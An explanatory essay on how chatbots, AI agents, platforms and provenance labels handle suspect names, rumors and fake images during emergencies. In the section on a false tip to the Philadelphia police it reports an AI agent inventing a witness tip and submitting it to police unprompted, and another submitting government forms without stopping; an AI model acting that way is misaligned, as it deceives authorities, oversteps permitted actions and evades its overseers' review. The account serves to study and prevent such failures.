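| Direct the user to an official tip line | Gives the number from the police appeal | Police may receive more guesses |
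| Offer a non-realistic picture | Draws a green coat instead of making a photo of Marta in one | A drawing may attract less attention |
| Delay an irreversible action | Drafts a message to the nephew's employer but waits for the neighbour to approve it | Waiting is dangerous when someone needs help |

A chatbot that withholds a name also has to leave out details that identify the person. In a small town, "the relative who argued with her on Tuesday" identifies the nephew as surely as his name does. If police have not named anyone, saying so is more accurate and useful than "I can't share the name," which suggests that the chatbot knows who did it.

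Asking why a user wants information can help the chatbot choose a useful reply. If a neighbour wants a man's address to check that he is all right, the chatbot can explain how to ask the police for a welfare check instead of giving out the address. Asking cannot screen out dangerous users, though, because a man with a grudge can claim to be a worried cousin. The chatbot should also provide whatever is safe before it asks anything, such as a hospital's phone number for a woman looking for her sister.

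A model should take a tip line number from a current official notice, since the number in its training data may be out of date. It can also help the user write a better tip by asking what they saw, where and when. A user who has only read a theory online has little to add, and the model can explain this before they call.

### Two replies to "Who is the shooter?"

Suppose a gunman opens fire in a shopping centre at 4 p.m., and ten minutes later a user asks a chatbot, "Who is the shooter?" Police have published one short notice, and people on social media are already passing around a name. A good reply might be:

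> I found no official statement that names anyone. At 4:06 p.m. police said they were responding to gunfire at the shopping centre and told people to stay away. They have not said whether the attacker is still there. If you are inside, leave if you can do so safely. If you can't, hide, silence your phone and call the emergency number when it is safe to talk. I checked at 4:10 p.m., and this could change within minutes.

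The reply answers the question in one sentence and then turns to safety, because the user may be in the building. It doesn't mention the name on social media, even to call it unconfirmed, since the user may not have seen it.

By 2 a.m., ten hours after the attack, police have arrested someone and the name is all over social media. The chatbot can now give more information:

> Police have not named the attacker. At 11:40 p.m. they said they had arrested a 31-year-old man and were not looking for anyone else. I found no report that prosecutors have charged him. Names are circulating online, but I found no official or reliable source that confirms one. Police plan to give an update at 9 a.m. If you saw or filmed something, their latest notice has a number to call. I checked at 2:00 a.m.

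This reply attributes the arrest to the police and gives the time, because an arrested man may turn out to be innocent, as happened at Brown. If prosecutors had charged him, the reply could give his name and the charge. If police had instead named an armed suspect still at large, the reply should begin with his name, his description and the instruction not to approach him.

### Do people take a chatbot's doubts seriously?

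A hedge is useful only if it changes what the reader believes. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had people answer medical questions using a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began by expressing doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They still accepted some of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. If this carries over to emergencies, "I'm not sure, but it may be this man" would still lead some people to accuse him, so a hedge doesn't make it safe to give an unconfirmed name.

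Long answers can also mislead readers. Steyvers and colleagues reported in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) that people overestimated how accurate a model's answers were, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. Matching the wording to the model's actual confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy. A chatbot that knows very little ten minutes after an attack should therefore keep its reply short.

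Partial answers also seem to annoy people less than refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng and colleagues asked several hundred people to rate responses to sensitive requests. Participants viewed replies that gave general information without the risky details much less negatively than flat refusals. The ratings measure satisfaction rather than safety. None of these three experiments involved frightened people during an attack, who may miss a hedge that a paid participant would notice.

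### Prompts and limits on social media

Researchers have done much more work on people who are about to share something. An accuracy prompt is a reminder to think about whether a claim is true. In the most common experiment, participants judge the accuracy of one neutral headline, then say how likely they would be to share each of several true and false headlines. Pennycook and Rand (2022) combined 20 of their own experiments, with 26,863 participants, in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*. The prompts reduced willingness to share false headlines by 10 percent, from about 0.34 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and had no clear effect on willingness to share true ones.

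The same analysis reports a 72 percent improvement in "sharing discernment", the gap between people's willingness to share true headlines and false ones. The prompt increased that gap by only 0.04, which is a large percentage because the gap was about 0.05 without a prompt.

Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, independently repeated one of the group's earlier experiments, on COVID-19 headlines, and found no effect among their first 701 participants. The replication rules then required them to recruit more people, and with 1,583 in total they found an effect about half the size of the original. They didn't adjust their statistics for having tested twice, so the second result is weaker evidence than it looks. They also saw hints that the prompt worked mainly on the first few headlines, whereas Pennycook and Rand found no significant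 decline in its effect.

Martel, Rathje and colleagues from both camps later worked together on a larger analysis of 21 experiments, *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*. They analysed the data in 70 ways, and prompts improved discernment every time. The effect on what people say they would share therefore seems real but small.

Its effect on what people actually share is smaller still. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Pennycook and nine co-authors, 2024) reports two field experiments. In one, a team at Meta randomly assigned 33 million Facebook users to see either accuracy prompts or ordinary ads. Among users who had shared misinformation the week before, the prompts cut the number who shared it in the next hour by 2.6 percent. Over the full three weeks, in which users saw about three prompts each, the researchers detected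 no effect.

On Twitter, researchers showed people about three prompts a day for more than a week. Among active users who had recently shared low-quality content, the chance of sharing more of it fell by 3.7 to 6.3 percent. The two results suggest that prompts need to be repeated often, although the experiments also differed in their users and definitions of misinformation.

The choice of time period can distort field results. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, advertised a video about emotional manipulation to Twitter users and found no meaningful change in what they posted. Only about 7.5 percent of the targeted users may have seen the video, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether it works. The researchers also showed that comparing different periods, from an hour to several days, could produce significant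 effects in opposite directions. The Facebook experiment had far more users and much better control over who saw the prompts, but its one-hour result still may not hold for a whole day.

Interrupting people as they share a false post may deter them more than an ad would. In *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025), participants who had chosen to share a false post saw a prompt and then decided again. Depending on the prompt, 66 to 78 percent still shared it. Some of the others may have changed their minds just because they were asked twice.

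Twitter tried a different interruption in 2020, asking users who were about to retweet an article they hadn't opened whether they wanted to read it first. The company reported that more people then opened the articles. Reading the article helps when a headline misrepresents an accurate story, but anyone who opened the fake interview with the invented Bondi rescuer would have found more false details.

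WhatsApp limited forwarding in India in 2018, after mobs attacked people rumored to be kidnapping children. In 2020 it also stopped users from forwarding a message to more than one chat at a time if the message had already been forwarded many times. WhatsApp reported a steep fall in such messages. The limit doesn't require anyone to read private messages, but it slows a genuine flood warning as much as a false accusation.

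### What a 20 percent cut in sharing can do

A modest cut in sharing can stop a rumor if its reproduction number is only slightly above 1. If each sharer leads to an average of 1.2 new ones and people become 20 percent less likely to share, the number falls to

1.2 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.96,

and the rumor starts to shrink. The table shows what happens if ten people start such a rumor and each round of sharing takes 20 minutes.

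| Cut in sharing | Reproduction number | Total sharers after six hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 1,547 |
| 2.6 percent | 1.17 | 1,088 |
| 10 percent | 1.08 | 414 |
| 20 percent | 0.96 | 135 |

With the 20 percent cut, the rumor would eventually stop at about 250 people. Even with a 2.6 percent cut, almost a third fewer people would share it, because the reduction compounds over 18 rounds. But this assumes that everyone shares less for six hours, while Facebook's 2.6 percent applied to previous sharers of misinformation for one hour. Faster rumors need larger cuts. A rumor with a reproduction number of 1.5 would still be growing after a 20 percent cut, and it would take a cut of more than a third to stop it.

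A more realistic simulation gives smaller benefits. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) fits a model of how posts spread to 10.5 million tweets from 454 bursts of misinformation around the 2020 US election. In this model, a 20 percent cut in sharing reduced total posts by 40 percent, compared with 91 percent fewer sharers in the example above. One reason is that interest in a rumor can fade on its own in the model, so a cut has less time to compound.

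They also simulated several mild measures together:

- a prompt that reduces sharing by 10 percent
- a slight slowing of 5 percent of the content after two hours, with the removal of a fifth of that content after four hours
- continued bans on accounts that Twitter had already removed
- bans on verified or very large accounts that spread misinformation in three separate incidents

The combination reduced posts by 53 percent, compared with 26 percent for the 10 percent prompt alone. A stricter version of the combination reduced them by 63 percent.

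Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not test these figures in an experiment without Twitter's cooperation. They expected their model to fail when a story received heavy news coverage, because people then learn of it outside Twitter, and they excluded one such set of election rumors. A mass shooting gets that kind of coverage almost immediately, so the percentages may not apply to it. A newer simulation, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), applied the measured effect of short educational videos on YouTube to sharing on Twitter, and the benefit remained small.

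### Why a chatbot differs from a sharing button

A chatbot may be the user's first source for the name or picture, so it can stop a false claim before the user has anything to share, whereas a prompt beside a sharing button reaches people who have already seen the claim.

A chatbot can also give people a reason to doubt what they believe. Lin and Pennycook note that accuracy prompts reduce sharing only to the extent that people believe the content is false. A general reminder about accuracy won't deter neighbours from sharing the accusation if they are convinced that Marta's nephew killed her. They might hesitate if a chatbot tells them that police have not said anyone harmed her.

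But a chatbot affects only the people who consult it. Suppose one in ten people about to share the rumor asks a chatbot first, and half of those who ask decide not to share it. Sharing falls by 5 percent, which lowers the reproduction number from 1.2 to 1.14, so the rumor keeps growing. The effect could be larger when a chatbot replies in public, as Grok does on X, because everyone in the conversation may see the answer, whether it is right or wrong.

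### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software, need stricter limits than chatbots that only answer questions. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The model "posed as someone with information" (Viviani, 2026, *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police*).

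According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), no user had asked the model to submit the false tip. The model was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly selected webpages, one of which had a police tip form. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms.

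In the tip, the writer claimed to recall seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model had imitated a typical tip, and a detective who took it seriously would have been looking for a witness who didn't exist.

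The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, though police did not explain why. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems fair for an old case and a tip that nobody read. During a live search, the same mistake could have sent officers to the wrong street. The searches in Lancashire and Calgary both ended within four weeks, so a review that took 72 days would have caught the mistake too late.

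Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also said it was changing its training, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

### Asking before acting

If the software had required a person to approve the tip, that person would have read "I recall seeing someone" and known that nobody had seen anything. In an automated test there may be nobody to ask, in which case the model should not send the form.

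A written instruction to wait may not be enough. Fortune reports that in a separate incident an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping first. Developers can build a firmer limit into the software by letting the agent fill in a form but requiring the user to click to send it.

The confirmation should show the message's recipient and exact text, and mark any statement the user didn't supply. For a tip, it could also include the question "Did you see this yourself?" If Marta's neighbour saw a man near the bridge at 7 p.m., the tip should include that. Her belief that he was the nephew and had killed Marta should appear as her opinion, if at all.

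Asking for confirmation won't stop someone who is lying or who sincerely believes a rumor. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it warned, in a passage quoted by BGR, that agents told to act boldly on apparent wrongdoing could make mistakes if users gave them incomplete or misleading information. A neighbour's account of the nephew would be both incomplete and misleading. An agent should therefore never contact the police about him on its own initiative, and if the neighbour asks it to, it should keep her observations separate from her conclusions.

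The main drawback of confirmation is delay. If a user trapped by floodwater asks an assistant to call for help, she may not have time to confirm the request or be able to respond. The assistant could instead show a cancel button for a few seconds, then make the call unless she presses it. But it should not send a message that accuses someone unless the user explicitly approves it. A call that sends police to another person's address needs the same approval, because hoax calls of this kind have led to deaths.

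People pay less attention to warnings they see often. If an agent asks for approval before each of 40 clicks and only the last click sends anything, the user will probably approve it without reading the request. In the Twitter experiment, the researchers used 50 different videos so that people wouldn't start ignoring the prompts. An agent can avoid much of the problem by asking only before steps that affect other people or that the user can't undo.

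Questions can also drive away witnesses. A woman who saw a violent neighbour near the river may only be willing to report it anonymously, which many police tip lines allow. An agent that demanded her name and her relationship to him before passing on the tip might leave the police with no tip. Asking what she saw, where and when is enough to make the tip useful.

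## Do labels and watermarks work during an emergency?

Some fake pictures will get past every refusal and confirmation step. Developers and platforms can still tell people where a picture came from by signing the file, hiding a watermark in the pixels or adding a visible label. All of these work well on an untouched file, but during an emergency people often see screenshots and cropped copies instead.

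### How a picture carries its history

The main standard for signed files comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose signed records are known as content credentials. Suppose a volunteer has an image generator draw Marta in her green coat. The generator writes a record that names the tool, identifies it as AI, and gives the time the picture was made. It also calculates a hash, a value that changes if anyone alters the picture. It signs both with a secret key that only the generator's company holds, and stores everything in the file. Later, someone else's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature with a matching public key. If both checks succeed, the record came from that company and nobody has changed the picture since.

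If the volunteer crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a signed note of the crop. Other programs usually drop the record or leave one whose hash no longer matches. A screenshot is a new file, so it has no record. Cameras can sign photos too, but a signature doesn't show that the scene was real, because a camera would also sign a photo of a fake picture on a screen.

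An invisible watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive when the file's metadata is lost. OpenAI now uses Google's watermark, SynthID, while Meta has its own, according to EBU (2026), an association of public broadcasters.

In a simplified version of such a watermark, a secret pattern gives each pixel a value of +1 or −1, and the generator changes the pixel's brightness by that amount. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so the change is too small to see. To find the mark, a detector subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel's brightness, multiplies the result by the pixel's pattern value, and adds up the products. In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative products nearly cancel out. The mark adds 1 to each product, so the total for a picture of 400 by 400 pixels is about 160,000 higher.

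If brightness typically differs from the average by 50, chance alone moves the total by about 50 × √160,000 = 20,000. The mark adds eight times that, so the detector will almost always find it. If someone crops the picture to a quarter of its area, the mark adds 40,000 and chance about 10,000, a ratio of four. In a crop of one sixteenth, perhaps just the face, the ratio is two. About one unmarked picture in 44 would score that high by chance, so detection is no longer reliable. Real watermarks use trained neural networks and are more robust, but a small crop also contains less of their signal.

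Tests have found that detectors can miss AI images that have been cropped or rephotographed. EBU reports that in July 2026 Reuters cropped some of Meta's AI images and Meta's own detector then missed them. Meta replied that heavy cropping can remove the signal. EBU also saw SynthID fail on a photo of a screen showing a Google AI image.

| Mark | Exact copy of the file | Cropped copy | Screenshot or photo of a screen |
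|---|---|---|---|
| Signed credentials | Survive | Survive only if the editing program supports them | Lost |
| Invisible watermark | Survives | Usually survives a light crop, may not survive a heavy one | Often survives a screenshot, may fail in a photo of a screen |
| Words drawn into the picture | Survive | Lost if the crop leaves them out | Survive if they are in the frame |
| Label shown beside a post | Lost, because it isn't in the file | Lost | Survives only if the user captures it too |

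When a watermark survives, it can quickly show that a picture is AI-generated. Full Fact found one from OpenAI's tools in the fake portraits of the two Cleveland police officers. But if a detector finds no mark, the picture may still be AI-generated, because it may come from a tool that the detector doesn't cover or someone may have removed the mark.

Other detectors look for statistical traces of AI instead of a deliberate mark. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) found that these detectors recognised real images better than fake ones and struggled with partly altered photos. Most of them classified as real an altered picture, posted by the White House, of a woman arrested in Minneapolis. The picture of the unmasked agent was also an altered version of a real image.

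### The fake video of Haifa

On 15 June 2025, two days into a 12-day war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings and smoke. Text on the video read "Live now" and named Haifa, an Israeli city that Iranian missiles were hitting at the time. The person who posted it was in the Philippines. The page had 161,000 followers, and the video got more than 700,000 views.

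The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) describes how Meta's safeguards failed for one AI-generated video. Six users reported it a total of nine times, but Meta's automated systems never sent it to a human reviewer. Another system queued it for outside fact-checkers the day it appeared. They had more material than they could review and never got to it, although AFP had debunked a very similar video. Meta had already activated its crisis protocol for both countries, but this did not change its automated moderation.

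Meta told the Board that the video did not have to come down because it was unlikely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm. No outside partner had warned the company about it. Meta did not label the video either. It could automatically label only still images, so a video got the ordinary "AI Info" label only if the user said they had used AI. Only Meta's in-house policy staff can apply the stronger "High Risk AI" label, and they didn't see the video until the Board took the case that November. They decided that too much time had passed by then for a label to be relevant.

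On 10 March 2026 the Board ruled that Meta should have applied the stronger label, but agreed that the video didn't need to come down. It found that a system relying on users' honesty and rare human reviews could not cope with the volume of AI content in a crisis. The page was posing as a news outlet, so its owner would not have admitted that the footage was fake. After the Board asked about the page, Meta investigated and disabled three accounts behind it, which removed the page and the video. This suggests that investigating suspicious accounts may sometimes work better than reviewing videos one at a time.

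Even the stronger label would have had a limited effect. Meta doesn't show posts with this label to fewer people, though users who try to share one may see a warning first. Some Board members thought Meta should also stop recommending such posts.

Meta answered the Board's seven recommendations on 8 May. It declined to write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content, and said its existing work already covered a recommendation not to depend on outside partners for warnings. It reported partial progress on three others, on detection, watermarks and content credentials. It was still studying whether it could use the high-risk labels more often and publish its penalties for users who don't disclose AI content. In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, the Board's co-chair, Mansour (2026), complained that some earlier recommendations had stayed under study for more than two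 years.

### How many fakes reach viewers with a label?

A label appears only if the generator marks the picture, the mark survives, and the platform reads it and displays the result. Suppose that generators mark 60 percent of fakes, half of those marks survive, and platforms display a label for 80 percent of the survivors. The share of fakes that reach viewers with a label is then

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.24,

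or 24 percent. Out of 1,000 fakes, 760 have no label. Perfect display would raise the share only to 30 percent, while perfect survival would raise it to 48. If all three figures rose to 90 percent, 73 percent of fakes would have a label.

If only 24 percent of fake pictures are labeled, a missing label is weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose people post 10,000 pictures of an emergency and 1,000 of them are fake. Without labels, each picture has a 10 percent chance of being fake. If 240 of the fakes are labeled, 760 of the 9,760 unlabeled pictures are still fake, or 7.8 percent.

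These figures are hypothetical, but audits have also found low coverage. In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled 169. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools (*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*). LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67 percent. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105 images. Indicator made the files itself, so copies that have passed through several phones would probably be labelled less often.

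AI companies label their files in different ways, and platforms don't check for every kind of label. Meta AI used an older kind of photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google used different versions of the C2PA standard. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), from a standards body for the news industry, says that Instagram seemed to read only the older kind and LinkedIn only C2PA. Pinterest read both but missed Google's version. Generators could fix much of this mismatch by using both methods, as IPTC recommends.

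### Meta's new limits on unlabelled fakes

On 2 December 2026 Meta announced that Instagram and Facebook would stop recommending unlabeled realistic AI-generated content. The change took effect immediately and extended an existing rule on video and audio to still images, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026). An earlier Meta help page had used a picture of a person riding a bull as an example of content that needed no label.

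When Meta detects an unlabelled fake, it notifies the poster, who can add a label or ask for a review. If an account keeps breaking the labelling rule, Meta will stop recommending it to new people. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the rule doesn't cover obviously unreal content or minor edits.

This penalty gives people who rely on recommendations a reason to be honest, and it would have applied to the Haifa video if Meta had detected it. But it only covers recommendations, so a page with 161,000 followers could still show them a fake. In an emergency, people also send pictures to friends and neighbourhood groups, so a fake picture of Marta's nephew in handcuffs could reach most of her town.

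The rule also allows Meta to recommend labelled fakes. If someone posts an invented face of a suspect and discloses that AI made it, Meta may still show it to strangers unless another rule applies.

Meta will sometimes make the opposite mistake and limit a real video. Instagram acknowledges that its systems may get this wrong, and in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, Hutchinson (2026) expects more false positives. A review may come too late for someone who has filmed a bridge that is about to collapse.

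### Do labels change what people believe and share?

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and the UK. Participants rated news headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them when they were labelled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false, and even if a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. An AI label therefore works as a mild general warning, which also discourages people from believing and sharing accurate information.

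Labeling some fakes can also make the unlabeled ones look more trustworthy. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues asked people which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any labels, people would consider sharing 29.8 percent of the false headlines. When some of the false headlines had a "false" stamp, the figure was 16.1 percent for those and 36.2 percent for the false ones without a stamp, apparently because people assumed that somebody had checked the unstamped headlines.

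Combining these results with the 24 percent coverage above gives an awkward answer. People would share

0.24 × 16.1 + 0.76 × 36.2 = 31.4 percent

of the fakes, slightly more than with no labels at all. On these numbers, labels reduce sharing only when they cover more than about 32 percent of fakes. This is a rough guide, because "false" is a stronger message than "AI-generated", and people may read less into a missing label when labels are rare. The experiment also suggests a remedy. When the researchers marked some true headlines as true, people would have shared only 26.9 percent of the unmarked false ones.

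Content credentials could do something similar for real photographs, but people may misread them. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng and colleagues showed credentials to 595 people in the US and the UK. The credentials often helped people doubt deceptive images, but when they were incomplete or invalid, some people also stopped believing honest images. Cropping an honest photo of a flood may be enough to break its credentials.

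### Why a label doesn't clear an innocent person

An AI label shows that someone used AI to make a picture, but not whether the accusation posted with it is true. Even if the invented face of the agent in Minneapolis had carried a label, users could still have searched for people who looked like it. Some might have taken "AI" to mean that a computer had worked out what was under the mask. A more useful label would have read "The lower half of this face is invented and cannot identify anyone."

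Even a clear warning may not undo the impression a fake makes. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a fake video of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many participants who had been told it was fake, including some who believed the warning, still relied on it when judging the person's guilt.

People can also use a genuine photograph to accuse the wrong person. After the Bondi attack, people posted a real picture of a Sydney man who shared a suspect's name. Content credentials would have correctly shown that the picture was unaltered, and some viewers might have taken that as support for the accusation. The man needed a correction saying he was not the suspect. For the same reason, a developer should not let a user accuse Marta's nephew just because the picture will have a label.

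### When people doubt real footage

As fakes become common, people can dismiss real evidence by calling it AI-generated. Researchers call this advantage for liars the "liar's dividend". WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, says that people have dismissed authentic footage of civilian casualties in the Middle East as fabricated. The Oversight Board noticed the same problem during protests in Iran and the US capture of Venezuela's president in 2026, when some people called fakes real and others called real footage fake.

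*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing a real scandal as misinformation, using five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. The tactic won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The experiments predate the wide availability of convincing AI video, so video may now offer less protection against the tactic.

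A correct label can also mislead people about a real event. During the 2025 war, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran that forensic analysts later judged to be probably AI-generated. The attack did happen, but a viewer who saw only the words "AI-generated" might have concluded that it had not. A better label would add that other evidence confirmed the attack.

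Labels can also be too broad. In 2024 Meta's "Made with AI" label appeared on photos with only minor AI edits, which surprised the people who posted them. Meta changed it to "AI info", according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. The new wording is less accusing, but it covers both retouched photos and invented scenes, and during an emergency viewers mostly want to know which they are looking at.

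### Provenance for a chatbot's answer

For text, the source of the facts matters more than whether AI wrote the words. Software for detecting AI-written text is also unreliable. One tool rated a human-written report about the US-Iran war as 88 percent AI and offered to remove the traces for a fee, according to Dawn's *Dubious AI detectors drive ‘pay-to-humanise’ scam*.

A chatbot can instead put the source and time of each claim in the sentence itself, as in the sample replies about the shopping centre shooting. A link or a note at the bottom is lost when a user copies one line into a group chat, but "at 4:50 p.m. the university announced that someone was in custody" keeps its source and time. Readers can then check the claim against its source, though this doesn't guarantee that the claim is accurate.

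The answer should also show what has changed. After the Brown shooting, a chatbot could have added this note at 5:15 p.m.:

> Correction: at 4:55 p.m. this answer said that someone was in custody, based on a university announcement. The university withdrew the announcement at 5:11 p.m.

A user who returns to the conversation can then see which claim to stop repeating. The developer could also send the correction to everyone who received the earlier answer, but would need to keep a record of who had asked. If the answer named the wrong person, the correction should normally describe the mistake without repeating the name, so that people who missed the accusation don't learn of it from the correction.

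### What labelling laws require

Laws in the European Union, California and China now require some of these measures.

| Law | In force | AI companies | People who post | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content | Must label deepfakes, unless the use is personal and non-professional | No duty under Article 50 to display the marks |
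| California AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026; January 2027 for platforms; January 2028 for cameras | Hidden marks, an optional visible label and a free detector | No general duty | Must show users the provenance data they find, from 2027 |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Visible labels and hidden metadata | Must declare AI-generated content | Must check for marks and label content as AI-generated, possibly or suspected |

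In the EU, generators already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Fakes from before August need no label, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026). Old pictures that resurface in a new emergency may therefore have none.

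Article 50 also requires a label on AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A news site could therefore publish AI-written updates on a shooting without a label if an editor checks them.

The Act exempts personal use, so an ordinary X user who asks Grok to unmask a stranger and posts the result probably has no duty to label it, though xAI has to mark the file. A charity that publishes a realistic AI picture of Marta would probably have to label it, even though it means well. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, the duty applies even without intent to deceive, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026).

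California's law applies to AI providers with more than a million monthly users. After it took effect, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined 13 large providers and found that seven did not appear to have a public detector. Of the companies that did, only one had a detector that identified all of its own AI images. From 2027, California will also bar large platforms from knowingly removing provenance data where they can technically avoid it. This rule may help more than the duty to display marks, because the weakest step in the example above was keeping the marks intact.

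China's rules cover every step from generator to platform. But a platform that labels content as "suspected" AI on weak evidence could discredit a real video, and a government that controls the platforms could use such labels against footage it dislikes.

### The risk to people who film abuses

Content credentials can put the person holding the camera in danger. Suppose a woman films a police officer beating a man outside her building. If the file records the time, the device and her exact location, the officer's colleagues could find her flat. The C2PA standard doesn't require a name or a location, but a witness may not know what her phone recorded.

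Someone who films the police can remove the credentials that record the video's origin before posting it. But if platforms and viewers come to distrust footage without credentials, people will be more likely to believe the police than the person who filmed them. Videos like these can be decisive, as when they contradicted the official account of Alex Pretti's death. Platforms should therefore not treat missing credentials as a sign that a video is fake.

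A newsroom or human rights group could check the original in confidence, remove the details that identify her, and sign the copy it publishes. Viewers would then have to trust the organisation instead of the camera. The eyeWitness to Atrocities app, which the International Bar Association launched in 2015, takes a similar approach. It records when and where someone filmed, stores a secure copy for possible use in court, and lets the user remain anonymous.

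Checking a video can also expose the witness who filmed it. Anyone who uses Google's, OpenAI's or Meta's public detector has to give the company the file. A journalist who receives a witness's video should remove the location data from a copy before uploading it, and should ask whether the witness's voice or the view from her window could identify her.
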